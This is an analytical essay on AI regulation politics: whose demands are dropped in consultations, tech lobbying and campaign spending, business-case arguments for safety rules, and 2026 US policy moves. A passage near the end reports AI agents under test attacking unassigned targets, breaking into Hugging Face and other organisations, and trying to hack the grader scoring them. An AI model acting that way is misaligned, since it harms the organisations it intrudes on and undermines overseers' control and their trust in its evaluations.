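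In the United States, neither party has yet won much public trust on AI. Labow reports that 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, sees this lack of partisan division as an opportunity for whichever party can convince the public that it has the right approach. But a party gains only if voters notice how its AI policy differs from its opponent's and care enough to vote on it.

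## Whose demands are left out

Polls show large majorities for AI safety rules that legislators haven't passed, but this doesn't prove that those voters were excluded. Legislators routinely reject demands, often for good reasons, and groups that lose an argument tend to say that nobody listened. Distinguishing exclusion from ordinary defeat requires finding out where in the process the demand was dropped.

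### A test for exclusion

Suppose a labour ministry is writing rules on hiring software, and an association of older workers wants every rejected applicant to receive a reason. The demand can fail in four ways. The ministry may never consult the association. It may read the association's letter and publish a draft that omits the demand without explanation. The legislature may grant the right, and officials may then write guidelines that deny it to nearly all applicants. Or the ministry may reply that current software can't give reliable reasons and that a test for bias would protect applicants better.

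If the ministry gives a reply of that kind, the association has lost but has not been excluded. The other outcomes are only possible cases of exclusion, because each can have an innocent explanation.

| What happened to the demand | Evidence needed | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Officials never consulted the group | Invitations, attendance lists, deadlines | Someone else made the same demand |
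| Officials heard it, but it reached no text | Submissions, successive drafts, any official reply | The demand was too vague to write as a rule |
| The law granted it, but officials removed it in implementation | The statute beside the decree, guidelines and enforcement record | The statute was ambiguous or unworkable |
| Officials rejected it for stated reasons | A published reply that deals with the demand itself | Not exclusion, unless the reasons are a pretext |

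The Korean guidelines protect employers as "users" but leave out job applicants, whose demands may well have been removed during implementation. Australia's decision to drop its mandatory guardrails looks more like a reasoned rejection, because the government gave a reason that critics could dispute when it said existing law was enough.

It also helps to compare how officials treated similar demands from different groups. If the ministry ignored the association's two-page letter but adopted half of a trade body's two-page letter, lack of time can't explain the difference.

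### How a debate about cost narrows the field

An official who sees a rule mainly as a burden will naturally invite comments from the people who bear it. If she asks for evidence in euros, a company can send an invoice for its tests, while rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved. If she allows only 30 days for replies, the company can assign someone from its policy department, but an association for older workers may have a single employee who is busy answering the telephone. When she then sorts the replies into burdens and savings, she lists the applicant's right to a reason as a burden of perhaps 50,000 euros a year and records no benefit from it.

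Officials can leave out job applicants' demands without being hostile to applicants, and companies would have an advantage even if nobody mentioned competitiveness. In their paper on scoring AI policies, Carvão and colleagues summarise the economist George Stigler's argument that firms with concentrated stakes have more reason to influence rules than dispersed consumers do. Suppose a rule costs ten firms 200,000 euros each and saves 100,000 applicants an average of 40 euros in lost wages. The applicants gain 4 million euros and the firms lose 2 million, but each firm has good reason to hire a lobbyist, while hardly any applicant would write a letter over 40 euros. Anyone who blames the cost framing for an exclusion therefore has to show that it had an effect beyond this existing advantage.

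The wording of an official request for comment can provide some evidence of whose demands are left out. In February 2025 the Trump administration asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. NITRD, a federal office that coordinates information technology research, published the responses. Its page describes an aim of ensuring that burdensome requirements "do not hamper private sector AI innovation". A union that wanted a new requirement could reply, but it first had to challenge how the request was framed.

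### Consultations in Washington, Ottawa and Canberra

The White House received 10,068 responses that it considered relevant. Paul McCartney, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York and Sam Altman were among those who wrote or co-signed them (Tech Brew, 2025). *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) compared submissions from large technology companies, venture capital firms, universities and civil society groups, using both manual reading and text-analysis software. Private companies broadly supported American leadership and light regulation, though they were "far from monolithic". Civil society groups stressed trust, accountability and reducing risk.

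The July 2025 plan was much closer to what the companies wanted, but the administration also had aims of its own. IAPP's *AI in every home* notes that the plan went further than commenters had suggested on permits for data centres and chip factories, partly by promising to reduce environmental regulation. When a government's plan matches a company's letter, the company may have persuaded the government, or they may have agreed from the start.

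McCartney and hundreds of other artists wanted copyright law to keep applying when developers train models on their work, while OpenAI wanted the government to affirm that such training was lawful. Creators are a difficult case because the plan doesn't mention copyright, so it adopts neither demand. In a speech on the day he presented the plan, Trump did give a reason for opposing the artists' demand, saying that an AI programme couldn't succeed if it had to pay for every article or book it learned from.

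In Canada, the dispute was mostly about the length of the consultation and the choice of advisers. In October 2025 the government held a 30-day "sprint" to collect views on a new AI strategy and appointed a task force to advise it. More than 11,000 people took part in the sprint, but well over a hundred organisations and experts condemned the process in an open letter. They said that a month was too short, that the task force leaned towards industry, and that the questions focused more on economic benefits than on harms. Several groups then organised their own consultation.

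The government could answer that anyone was allowed to reply and that thousands did. This is a good answer to the claim that it consulted only industry, but a weaker one to the complaint about the questions. If a form has ten questions about growth and one about harm, a large number of replies won't correct the imbalance. The critics would still have to compare their demands with the strategy itself to show that the government excluded them, because a fair strategy can follow a bad consultation.

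How many ordinary people reply also depends on how a government asks them. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares consultations on AI in three countries and finds that the mix of respondents varied greatly with each government's outreach and design. In Australia, individuals were the largest group, with 161 replies (36 per cent), compared with 106 from firms and 65 from non-profit organisations. According to the paper's subtitle, policymakers "are not really listening" to citizens' concerns. This criticism is about what officials do with the replies, so it can't be tested by counting respondents.

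### Hurried simplification in Brussels

Attendance was much more lopsided for the EU's digital package, which included the Digital Omnibus on AI. Before proposing it, the Commission held five workshops called "reality checks". According to *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) by LobbyControl, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, 114 of the 138 participants (83 per cent) were companies and nine (less than 7 per cent) were civil society organisations. It is reasonable to ask companies how rules work in practice, but the people a rule protects also know something about this, for example whether they can get an answer when they ask why a program rejected them.

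Digital rights groups could also respond to the Commission's call for evidence. EDRi (2025) did so on 14 October 2025, in a submission that drew on the work of several member groups and warned that the simplification effort would undermine the EU's digital laws. The Commission published its proposal five weeks later, so EDRi was consulted but had to comment before it could see the amendments. One of them would have abolished the registration requirement for systems that companies themselves declare exempt.

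The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has criticised this kind of consultation. Her *Ombudsman finds maladministration in how Commission prepared urgent legislative proposals* concerns a package on companies' sustainability duties, changes to farm policy and laws against migrant smuggling. It does not cover the digital package. The Commission skipped impact assessments and public consultations for all three proposals because it considered them urgent. It gave its own departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the sustainability package.

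The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) closed the cases in June. The Commission had promised to rely mainly on calls for evidence when it was in a hurry. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was "not convinced" that this was enough, because a call comes at the very beginning, when people know little about the options. She thought they should also be able to comment on the Commission's preferred option. She also doubted whether reality checks give all sides a balanced hearing. Both criticisms fit what happened with the digital package, though she did not investigate it.

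EDRi (2026) told national governments that the digital proposal broke the same Better Regulation rules and should go back to the Commission. The Commission's excuse this time was that the AI amendments were technical, but the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* argues that the package makes substantive changes without a proper assessment of their effects. This dispute is likely to return, because in April 2026 the Commission announced a category of "targeted initiatives" for changes that don't significantly alter a law's objectives, and the Ombudsman could not yet tell which requirements would apply to them. An amendment that still aims to protect applicants but removes the means of checking on companies might count as targeted.

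### Demands that are hard to write into law

A demand can also disappear because lawyers can't turn it into a rule. In a master's thesis at Leiden University, *What Survives Legalisation?*, Lake (2026) proposes this as an alternative to the theory that lobbyists captured the EU's AI Act. He searched 326 position papers from the Commission's 2020 consultation, sentence by sentence, for phrases that signalled a belief, such as support for human oversight or worry about competitiveness. He sorted the papers into six clusters by what they emphasised, then compared the papers with the final Act.

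Demands about oversight, responsibilities and the design of rules were more visible in the Act than broad appeals to values. An inspector can check a requirement to keep records for ten years more easily than a requirement that AI respect human dignity. Broad claims about innovation strategy were also less visible, which suggests that industry's opponents were not the only ones to lose out. The clusters of papers also crossed the usual divisions between types of organisation. Civil society organisations supplied only about 44 per cent of the papers in the cluster that emphasised rights, and companies and universities supplied most of the rest.

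Lake says that similarity doesn't prove influence. His method matched only about nine per cent of sentences, and it measures how much a text discusses a theme. A paper arguing for more human oversight could therefore look like one arguing for less. His explanation fits vague demands well, but it can't explain why precise ones were left out. The Korean Human Rights Commission, for example, asked for a threshold of 10^25 operations, which is as easy to write into a decree as 10^26.

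### Workers and the people whom software judges

Workers have made precise demands as well. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares the Commission's proposals for the digital package with companies' lobbying papers. One proposal would limit people's right to obtain the personal data a company holds about them. Drivers for Uber and Ola used this right to find out how software had dismissed them, and when the companies refused, the drivers went to court and won in 2023. The proposal would let companies refuse people who "abuse" the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A dismissed driver usually wants the data to get his job back, so a company could call his request an abuse, although it would have to prove it.

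The two groups trace this change to companies such as Google, which had asked the German government for an exemption in the same article. But Google wanted to refuse requests that would take disproportionate effort, while the Commission wrote about the purpose of the request. Both wanted to narrow the right, but that doesn't show that the Commission copied Google.

The more important proposal for job applicants and borrowers would loosen the limits on fully automated decisions. A company could use an automated decision when it was necessary for a contract, even if a human could have made the decision instead. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl conclude that insurers, rather than the large technology companies, had the decisive influence on this proposal.

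The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry?* (2026) reports that seven of eight major changes align closely with what large technology companies wanted. That is suggestive, but the figure leaves out the demands that the Commission did not adopt. If the companies made 60 demands and the Commission adopted seven, they did much worse than if they had made eight. Meta, at least, complained that the proposal "falls significantly short" and called for a complete overhaul of the EU's digital rules.

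Unions also demand compensation for people who lose work to AI, but parliamentary speakers mention it so rarely that there are almost no texts it could have been removed from.

### Start-ups and open-source developers

Opponents of regulation mention small companies more often than any other group, but some of these companies feel excluded too. When Meta organised its open letter on European AI rules in September 2024, it presented the signatories as European business. LobbyControl found that at least a third of them worked for Meta, received money from it or had a close partnership with it. Some of them may have fully agreed with the letter, but a legislator who thought it represented independent start-ups would have been misled.

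Small and large companies often want different things. In Lake's study, start-ups and innovation networks were prominent in a cluster that asked for practical help, such as places to test products under a regulator's supervision. Large firms and business associations dominated another, which emphasised legal certainty and proportionate duties. A start-up with one product gains most from an exemption for small firms or a free testing service. A large developer gets nothing from either and would prefer a weaker rule for everyone. It might also tolerate a strict rule that it can afford and its smaller rivals can't, one of the outcomes Stigler predicted.

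A law that made developers responsible for what other people do with altered copies of their models would be especially hard on those who publish their models openly. A company that rents out access can cut off a customer who misuses it, but a developer can't take back a model that others have already downloaded. Representative Lofgren raised the danger to open models when she opposed California's SB 1047, so the demand did reach legislators. But Meta also publishes models, and an argument made on behalf of volunteers can serve a large company too. An exemption limited to developers with little revenue would show whose interest was at stake, since the volunteers would accept it and Meta would not benefit.

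### Lobbying and campaign money

The technology industry spends 151 million euros a year on lobbying in Brussels, over 50 per cent more than four years earlier, according to Kroet (2025) in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*. Meta spends 10 million, and Microsoft and Apple 7 million each. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* reports that the industry had the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, up from 699 in 2023. Between January and June 2025, companies reported meeting the Commission 146 times and members of Parliament 232 times, often to discuss AI rules.

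LobbyControl's 2026 report gives a smaller total, 73 million euros, because it counts only the 23 technology companies and associations that spend at least a million euros each. All these figures are lobbyists' own declarations in the EU's register, which contains errors. LobbyControl excluded at least 16 entries that seemed implausibly high. The money also pays for lobbying on competition, advertising and data protection, so nobody can say how much of it went on AI safety rules.

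LobbyControl cites an analysis by Table.Media which found that non-governmental organisations' share of meetings with commissioners' staff fell from 22 per cent under the previous Commission to 16 per cent under the present one. Companies had 40 per cent and business associations 29. But the number of meetings with companies also reached a record in 2025, so the organisations' share may have fallen without any drop in their number of meetings. For example, if the total rose from 1,000 meetings to 1,375, the same 220 meetings with these organisations would go from 22 to 16 per cent of the total. Even so, they may have less influence on officials who now have more meetings with companies.

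OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Meta, which lobbies on many other subjects, spent about $24 million in 2024. American companies and their owners can also put unlimited sums into independent election campaigns. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch a political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Meta set up its own funds. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, so both sides had money from AI companies, though in very unequal amounts.

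The November 2026 midterm results are a poor measure of what this money achieved. Leading the Future had said it would support candidates from both parties, so the number of seats each party won is little guide to its success. Even a high win rate among its candidates would be weak evidence that the spending worked, because donors like to back people who are already ahead. Its largest effect may be on politicians it never spends money against. A state legislator who has watched a fund spend millions to defeat a colleague may decide not to introduce a frontier AI bill, and election results would not show that. However, Doug Fiefia won his primary in Utah after the White House had attacked his bill, which may reassure legislators considering similar bills.

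### Access without influence, and influence without much access

Companies with excellent access do not always get what they want. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reports a claim that large technology companies had "structural advantages" in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Yet in July 2025 Meta refused to sign the finished code, saying that it went beyond the AI Act. In the Omnibus, governments kept a registration duty that digital rights groups supported and the Commission had proposed to abolish. Spain's support and public anger over fake intimate images also led to a new ban, although the law was meant to relieve companies.

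British musicians and writers won a clearer victory. In December 2024 the government proposed letting AI developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out, and called this its preferred option. Technology companies had better access to ministers, who wanted them to invest in Britain. More than a thousand musicians released an album of silent recordings in protest, and only about 3 per cent of those who answered the government's online questionnaire supported its plan. In March 2026 ministers announced that they no longer preferred it. The victory was partial, because in 2025 MPs had rejected a House of Lords amendment that would have made developers disclose which works they used.

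This case shows that outsiders can win, but creators are unusual outsiders. They include some of the most famous people in the country, and they could answer the cost argument in its own terms because they too were a national industry with something to lose. The creative industries contribute more than 120 billion pounds a year to the British economy. Rejected job applicants have no famous members and no economic output that a minister could quote, so the creators' success doesn't show that applicants would also get a hearing.

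### Catastrophic risk and present harm

Some of the sharpest accusations of exclusion are made by one group that wants regulation against another. The AI Now Institute argues that in 2023 fears about human extinction "often eclipsed" the harm that AI companies were already doing, and drew attention away from enforcing existing law. It cites a speech that Kamala Harris, then vice president, gave in London during the Bletchley Park summit. Harris called existential threats profound but said that other threats also required action, and described people whom faulty or discriminatory AI had already hurt.

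The institute adds that concern about catastrophe brought governments closer to the industry. Most of the resulting measures were voluntary, and companies such as Anthropic and Scale AI helped the American and British safety institutes develop their tests. The claim is plausible, because only a few companies had the models and staff these tests required. An official who wants to know whether a frontier model can help design a weapon has to talk to its developer, while one investigating hiring software can start with the applicants.

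One claim is that talk of AI catastrophe makes the public care less about present harms. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about AI as an existential threat became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias or misinformation. Overall, they remained more concerned about such immediate harms than about catastrophe.

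The other claim is that catastrophic risk takes up legislators' and officials' limited time and attention. The experiments did not test this, and the record is mixed. Biden's 2023 executive order dealt with both kinds of harm. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047 and bills on deepfakes, but not a bill against discrimination by automated decision systems. Business groups had campaigned hard against that bill, so their opposition explains its failure at least as well as competition from SB 1047 does.

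Trump's AI Action Plan is better evidence for the institute's side. It supports testing frontier models for national security risks and funding research on how to control them. It also directs the government's standards agency to delete references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk. The plan therefore addresses some concerns about catastrophe while removing concerns about discrimination from the guidance. But the administration had its own reasons to dislike anti-discrimination policy, and would probably have made that deletion even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction. The plan also imposes no binding duty on frontier developers.

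Groups focused on catastrophic risk have also had reason to feel shut out. According to the AI Now Institute, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, opened an investigation into an AI non-profit in April 2025, one of several attacks on groups that supported laws like SB 1047. Both camps lost influence when officials began to treat regulation mainly as an obstacle in a race.

The interests of catastrophic-risk groups and job applicants would conflict if Congress offered one side a law at the other's expense. Suppose a bill required audits against catastrophic misuse and in return cancelled every state rule on hiring software. Catastrophic-risk groups might accept it, but job applicants would lose the protection of those rules. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. If its sponsors need more votes from members who dislike the patchwork of state laws,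 overriding state rules on AI use is one of the few concessions they have left to offer.

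## Arguments that safety rules help industry

British musicians and writers did well in the copyright dispute partly because they were an industry too. Many supporters of AI safety rules also make a business case, arguing that the rules are good for AI companies. These arguments are counter-frames, because they present the rules as a condition of a healthy industry instead of a burden on it. Supporters say that rules win customers' trust, clarify firms' legal obligations, stop careless companies from undercutting careful ones, make producers pay for the harm they cause, or prevent an accident that would set the whole industry back.

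### Trust and legal certainty

The argument from trust is that some customers avoid AI because they fear it, and more of them will buy it if rules make it safer and they know this. *Position Paper* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025), two of whose authors work for the online classifieds company Adevinta, supports this view largely with comparisons from other industries. In 1959, an airline passenger in the United States or Canada had a one-in-25,000 chance of a fatal crash on each departure. In the United States and the EU, the chance is now about one in 29 million. The paper credits ever stricter safety rules for this improvement and says they also gave the public confidence in flying.

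Safer planes surely attracted passengers, although engines and navigation equipment improved over those decades too. The comparison also fits hiring software badly because a passenger who distrusts airlines can take the train, but an applicant can't avoid a program the employer has chosen. The program's maker needs the employer's trust, and an employer may care more about the hours the program saves than about the applicants it wrongly rejects.

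A safety test can pay for itself if it makes more customers trust a product enough to buy it. For a company that makes a profit of 4,000 euros a year on each customer, a test that costs 200,000 euros pays for itself within a year if it brings in 50 more customers. But a certificate that nobody checks might bring in the same 50, so this argument supports reassuring customers as much as protecting people.

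One argument for detailed safety rules is that they give companies legal certainty. AI companies already face laws on discrimination, data and product safety. If it is unclear what those laws require of a hiring program, a cautious firm overspends on lawyers or stays out of the market. With a detailed rule, the firm knows when it has done enough. Eguiluz and colleagues also recommend regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops and tests a product under a regulator's supervision and gets advice on how to comply. Europe's missing technical standards are good evidence for the legal certainty argument.

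However, companies' need for certainty supports finishing a rule but not making it strict, because a lenient rule can also be clear. South Korea's guidelines gave employers a fairly clear answer by treating them as users without duties, and a law that exempted all hiring software would be even clearer.

### Undercutting, liability and accidents

Common rules can help companies that want to be careful but can't afford to do so alone. For example, suppose two makers of hiring software each earn 1 million euros a year, and a bias test costs 200,000 euros. A company that tests while its rival doesn't also loses 200,000 euros in sales to the rival. Unless both test, a scandal about biased software will cost each of them 300,000 euros on average. The table shows what one company earns in each case.

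| | Rival tests | Rival doesn't test |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | 800,000 | 300,000 |
| Company doesn't test | 900,000 | 700,000 |

Whatever the rival does, the company earns more by not testing. The same is true for the rival, so neither tests and each earns 700,000 euros. If a law makes both test, each earns 800,000. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to frontier developers, which would each lose out by slowing down alone. *Regulate or stagnate* (2025), a brief from the European foreign policy think tank ECFR, makes a similar argument about countries. It broadly accepts that overregulation stifles innovation but argues that the real problem in the AI market is a lack of common rules.

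The rule has to bind every serious competitor, which a national law on frontier models can't do if some of them train their models in China. It also has to prevent a loss that the companies themselves would suffer. If the scandal cost each company only 100,000 euros, they would earn 900,000 each without tests and 800,000 with them, so the law would make both poorer. A smaller loss like this may be more realistic for hiring software, because most of the harm falls on applicants.

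Liability can change this calculation by making the company pay for harm to others. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two bills that would do so for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. The AI Agent Accountability Act, by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, and Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would both create a right to sue developers and operators over hacking. Many of the victims would be businesses, so liability protects one part of industry from another. This may be why the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, included liability rules in a roadmap that Lau and colleagues summarise.

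Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. A developer with $10 billion in assets that caused $200 billion in damage could pay for only 5 per cent of it. Its owners would therefore have too little reason to prevent the largest disasters, unless the law made them insure against such losses or meet safety duties in advance.

One argument for safety rules is that a single disaster could provoke a backlash that costs the industry more than prevention would have. Eguiluz and colleagues cite thalidomide, a drug that caused severe physical abnormalities in more than 10,000 babies and led American legislators to require rigorous trials of new medicines. The example supports the argument less than it seems to, because the drug industry kept growing despite the scandal and the new rules, while the children lived with the injuries. A company that rushes also keeps all the resulting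 sales but shares the backlash with its competitors, so companies may not slow down even if they correctly predict a disaster.

### The concession and the rights-based reply

All five arguments defend safety by its usefulness to industry, so they fail where a protection brings industry no net benefit. Suppose an AI accident has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost the industry 20 billion euros and everyone else 80 billion. Preventing it is worth 20 million euros a year to the industry and 100 million to the country as a whole. A rule that prevents it and costs developers 50 million a year is worth having, even though it costs the industry more than it saves.

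The argument that safety rules help industry is harder to make for hiring software. An employer with 200 good applicants for 20 jobs loses almost nothing if a program discards the 30 who are over 55. Testing the program for age bias would give those 30 a fair chance but might never make anyone money. Supporters who have spent years defending safety as profitable have little to tell a minister who asks about the financial return on this test.

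People who defend the test as a matter of rights don't need to show that it helps the economy. They think a country may not pursue growth by letting companies discriminate, just as it may not do so by allowing child labour. In 2020, a Dutch court ruled that SyRI, a government system that searched for welfare fraud, violated human rights, partly because outsiders couldn't see how it worked. Eguiluz and colleagues cite the case but wrongly connect it with the Dutch government's resignation, which followed a separate scandal over childcare benefits.

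Their paper shows how easily the two kinds of argument get mixed up. Its subtitle asks whether AI that systematically violates fundamental rights is innovation at all, and the paper answers by using "innovation" to mean only responsible innovation. Under that definition, a good rule can never hinder innovation, because nothing it stops counts as innovation. An opponent who worries about lost products will not accept this definition, and the paper doesn't need it, because if discrimination is wrong, it is wrong even when it is innovative.

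Appeals to rights don't settle everything either. The Dutch court still had to weigh privacy against the fight against fraud, and an inspector can't work out from a right to equal treatment whether to test a program every year or every five years. Appeals to rights also suit discrimination better than catastrophic risk, because even though a person clearly has a right not to die in a disaster, legislators still need to know how likely the disaster is before they can choose a precaution.

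### Whether large developers want rules that burden their rivals

Some critics suspect self-interest when a large company says that rules are good for business. A fixed cost is harder for small firms to bear, so a large company might welcome a rule that its smaller rivals can't afford. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) mentions that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to serve themselves.

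The timing of the essay encouraged this suspicion. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft for a public share sale. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. The Chinese newspaper Global Times went further, charging that the proposal was meant to hold back China through "regulatory monopolies", as quoted in Alberto's newsletter commentary *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

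Anthropic's published draft bill would cover only developers that train very large models and either earn more than 500 million dollars a year from AI or spend more than a billion on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A start-up with ten employees would have no obligations under the bill, which doesn't fit the simplest version of the charge against Anthropic, that it wants to crush small firms with paperwork.

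Frontier developers may have other commercial motives for supporting safety rules. If every frontier developer slows down, the leader stays ahead for longer, and Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company may also support a mild law to avoid a harsher one. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than a billion dollars in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to block the model, and no other agency could suspend it. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order against a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports.

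Sincere and insincere companies would make the same statements of concern, so those statements can't show whether a company is sincere. Its behaviour is more informative when the two kinds of company would act differently.

| What to examine | If the company wants to burden rivals | If its concern is sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Exemptions for small developers | It works to narrow them | It accepts them where the danger is small |
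| Duties that cost the company more than its rivals | It resists them | It accepts them |
| Private lobbying | It asks for less than it does in public | It asks for the same |
| A change in its position in the race | Its demands change with its rank | Its demands stay much the same |
| Precautions that no law requires | It drops them when they become expensive | It keeps them and can show what they cost |

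Anthropic's record is short and mixed. In September, the company promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, without waiting for a law. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, that it has begun working with them. Such access exposes the company's secrets and mistakes to outsiders, but OpenAI made the same promise, which reduces the competitive disadvantage. Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission, though outsiders would need to see the decisions and the amounts to judge that. The blogger Zvi, who wants far stricter measures, thinks the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

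Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which visible caution attracts staff, and sometimes customers, until other companies copy it. If he is right, precautions recover part of their cost, so a company with no concern for safety might take them too. Precautions would therefore be harder to interpret as evidence that a company cares about safety.

Any large company probably has mixed motives, but they don't determine whether a rule is good. If an audit would prevent a disaster, the country should want it even if the largest developer profits from it. Motives matter more when legislators let a company suggest the details, such as the revenue threshold or the definition of a dangerous model.

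### Whether the events of 2026 changed the debate

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They attacked targets that nobody had assigned them and, according to Amodei, tried to hack the grader that scored their work. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests.

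These incidents gave supporters of frontier duties a kind of evidence they had lacked, but did little to confirm the accident argument. Amodei concedes that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, and Karpf describes Anthropic a few weeks later preparing its share sale after two profitable quarters. Investors, at least, did not seem to think the industry had suffered the setback the argument predicts.

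On 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The programmer Simon Willison reports 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories did not ask for a pause, but they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means to deliberately pace automated AI development. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they reasoned that no company or country can slow down alone, which is the undercutting argument on a world scale. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, which probably made the letter easier to sign.

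The companies' leaders then became more specific. Reuters reported on 9 September that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules, two years after it had lobbied against California's SB 1047. A national law would also spare it from having to follow different laws in each state, so its position may have changed less than it seems. In his 12 September essay, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, then common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed with him about pacing. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that because laws take time, companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime.

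President Trump rejected a slowdown in the terms of the race argument. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, in Alberto's account, and on 26 September he said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". Three days later he and the heads of leading technology companies signed the White House accord. The signatories promised four layers of control:

- Technical controls to monitor what models can do and to keep them from entering other systems in unintended ways.
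- A team inside the company to check that those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board to oversee the others.

Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the accord's aim of developing AI "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public". The signatories thus used the trust argument to support a promise without legal force. A supporter of binding rules could accept the same wording, so the argument does little to settle whether rules should be binding. The signatories also wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

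No government auditor checks whether companies keep these promises, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no single testing method. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). The companies set their first deadlines only on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January. They will coordinate the work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to TNOnline's *EUA* (2026). Anyone worried about regulatory capture has reason to watch that group, because it may shape the standards that a later law adopts.

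On the day of the accord, Trump also issued an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allows, but the change of name places no new duties on developers.

The table compares the main American steps by what they oblige anyone to do.

| Step in 2026 | Main content | Legal force in late November |
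|---|---|---|
| Executive order on AI security, 2 June | Developers may give officials access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other partners | Voluntary for developers; authorises no compulsory licensing |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, 28 July | Request for an international effort | None |
| Amodei's essay, 12 September | Evaluators, common limits, global coordination | None; Anthropic carries out the first part by choice |
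| White House accord, 29 September | Four layers of control | Voluntary |
| Anthropic's draft bill, reported in November | Safety plans, outside reviews and incident reports for the largest developers | Private draft |
| American AI Security Act, 10 November | Review by the National Security Agency before release, for 30 days with a possible 30 more | Bill in committee |

The last of these bills, by the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, would go well beyond the June order. A developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing a model, unless the government missed its own deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. In September, senators were also negotiating a draft that would create a duty of care for AI firms, override state laws and let the federal government block unsafe models,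 according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

The administration imposed its firmest restrictions on developers that year under powers it already had, before the employees' letter. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. The administration refused to slow the industry for safety but was willing to do so for national security, which makes it harder to credit the July incidents with changing its policy.

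The intrusions may not have changed the companies' vocabulary much either. In June, before they occurred, Anthropic had welcomed Trump's order as strengthening American leadership in AI, and OpenAI had called for safety frameworks that promote "accountability and public trust", according to Fortune (2026). After July, the heads of the leading laboratories began saying that progress itself should be slower. This departs further from the cost frame than any claim about trust, because opponents of regulation had warned that a slower pace would be one of its costs.

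In September, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen pledged to curb AI and set out a vision of Europe shaping the race. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reports a mixed response from members of the European Parliament, with sceptics noting that most leading developers are based elsewhere. As with the similar argument in Britain, this objection is weaker for models that foreign companies sell in Europe. The Commission can already fine developers, so von der Leyen could do a good deal there without a new law.

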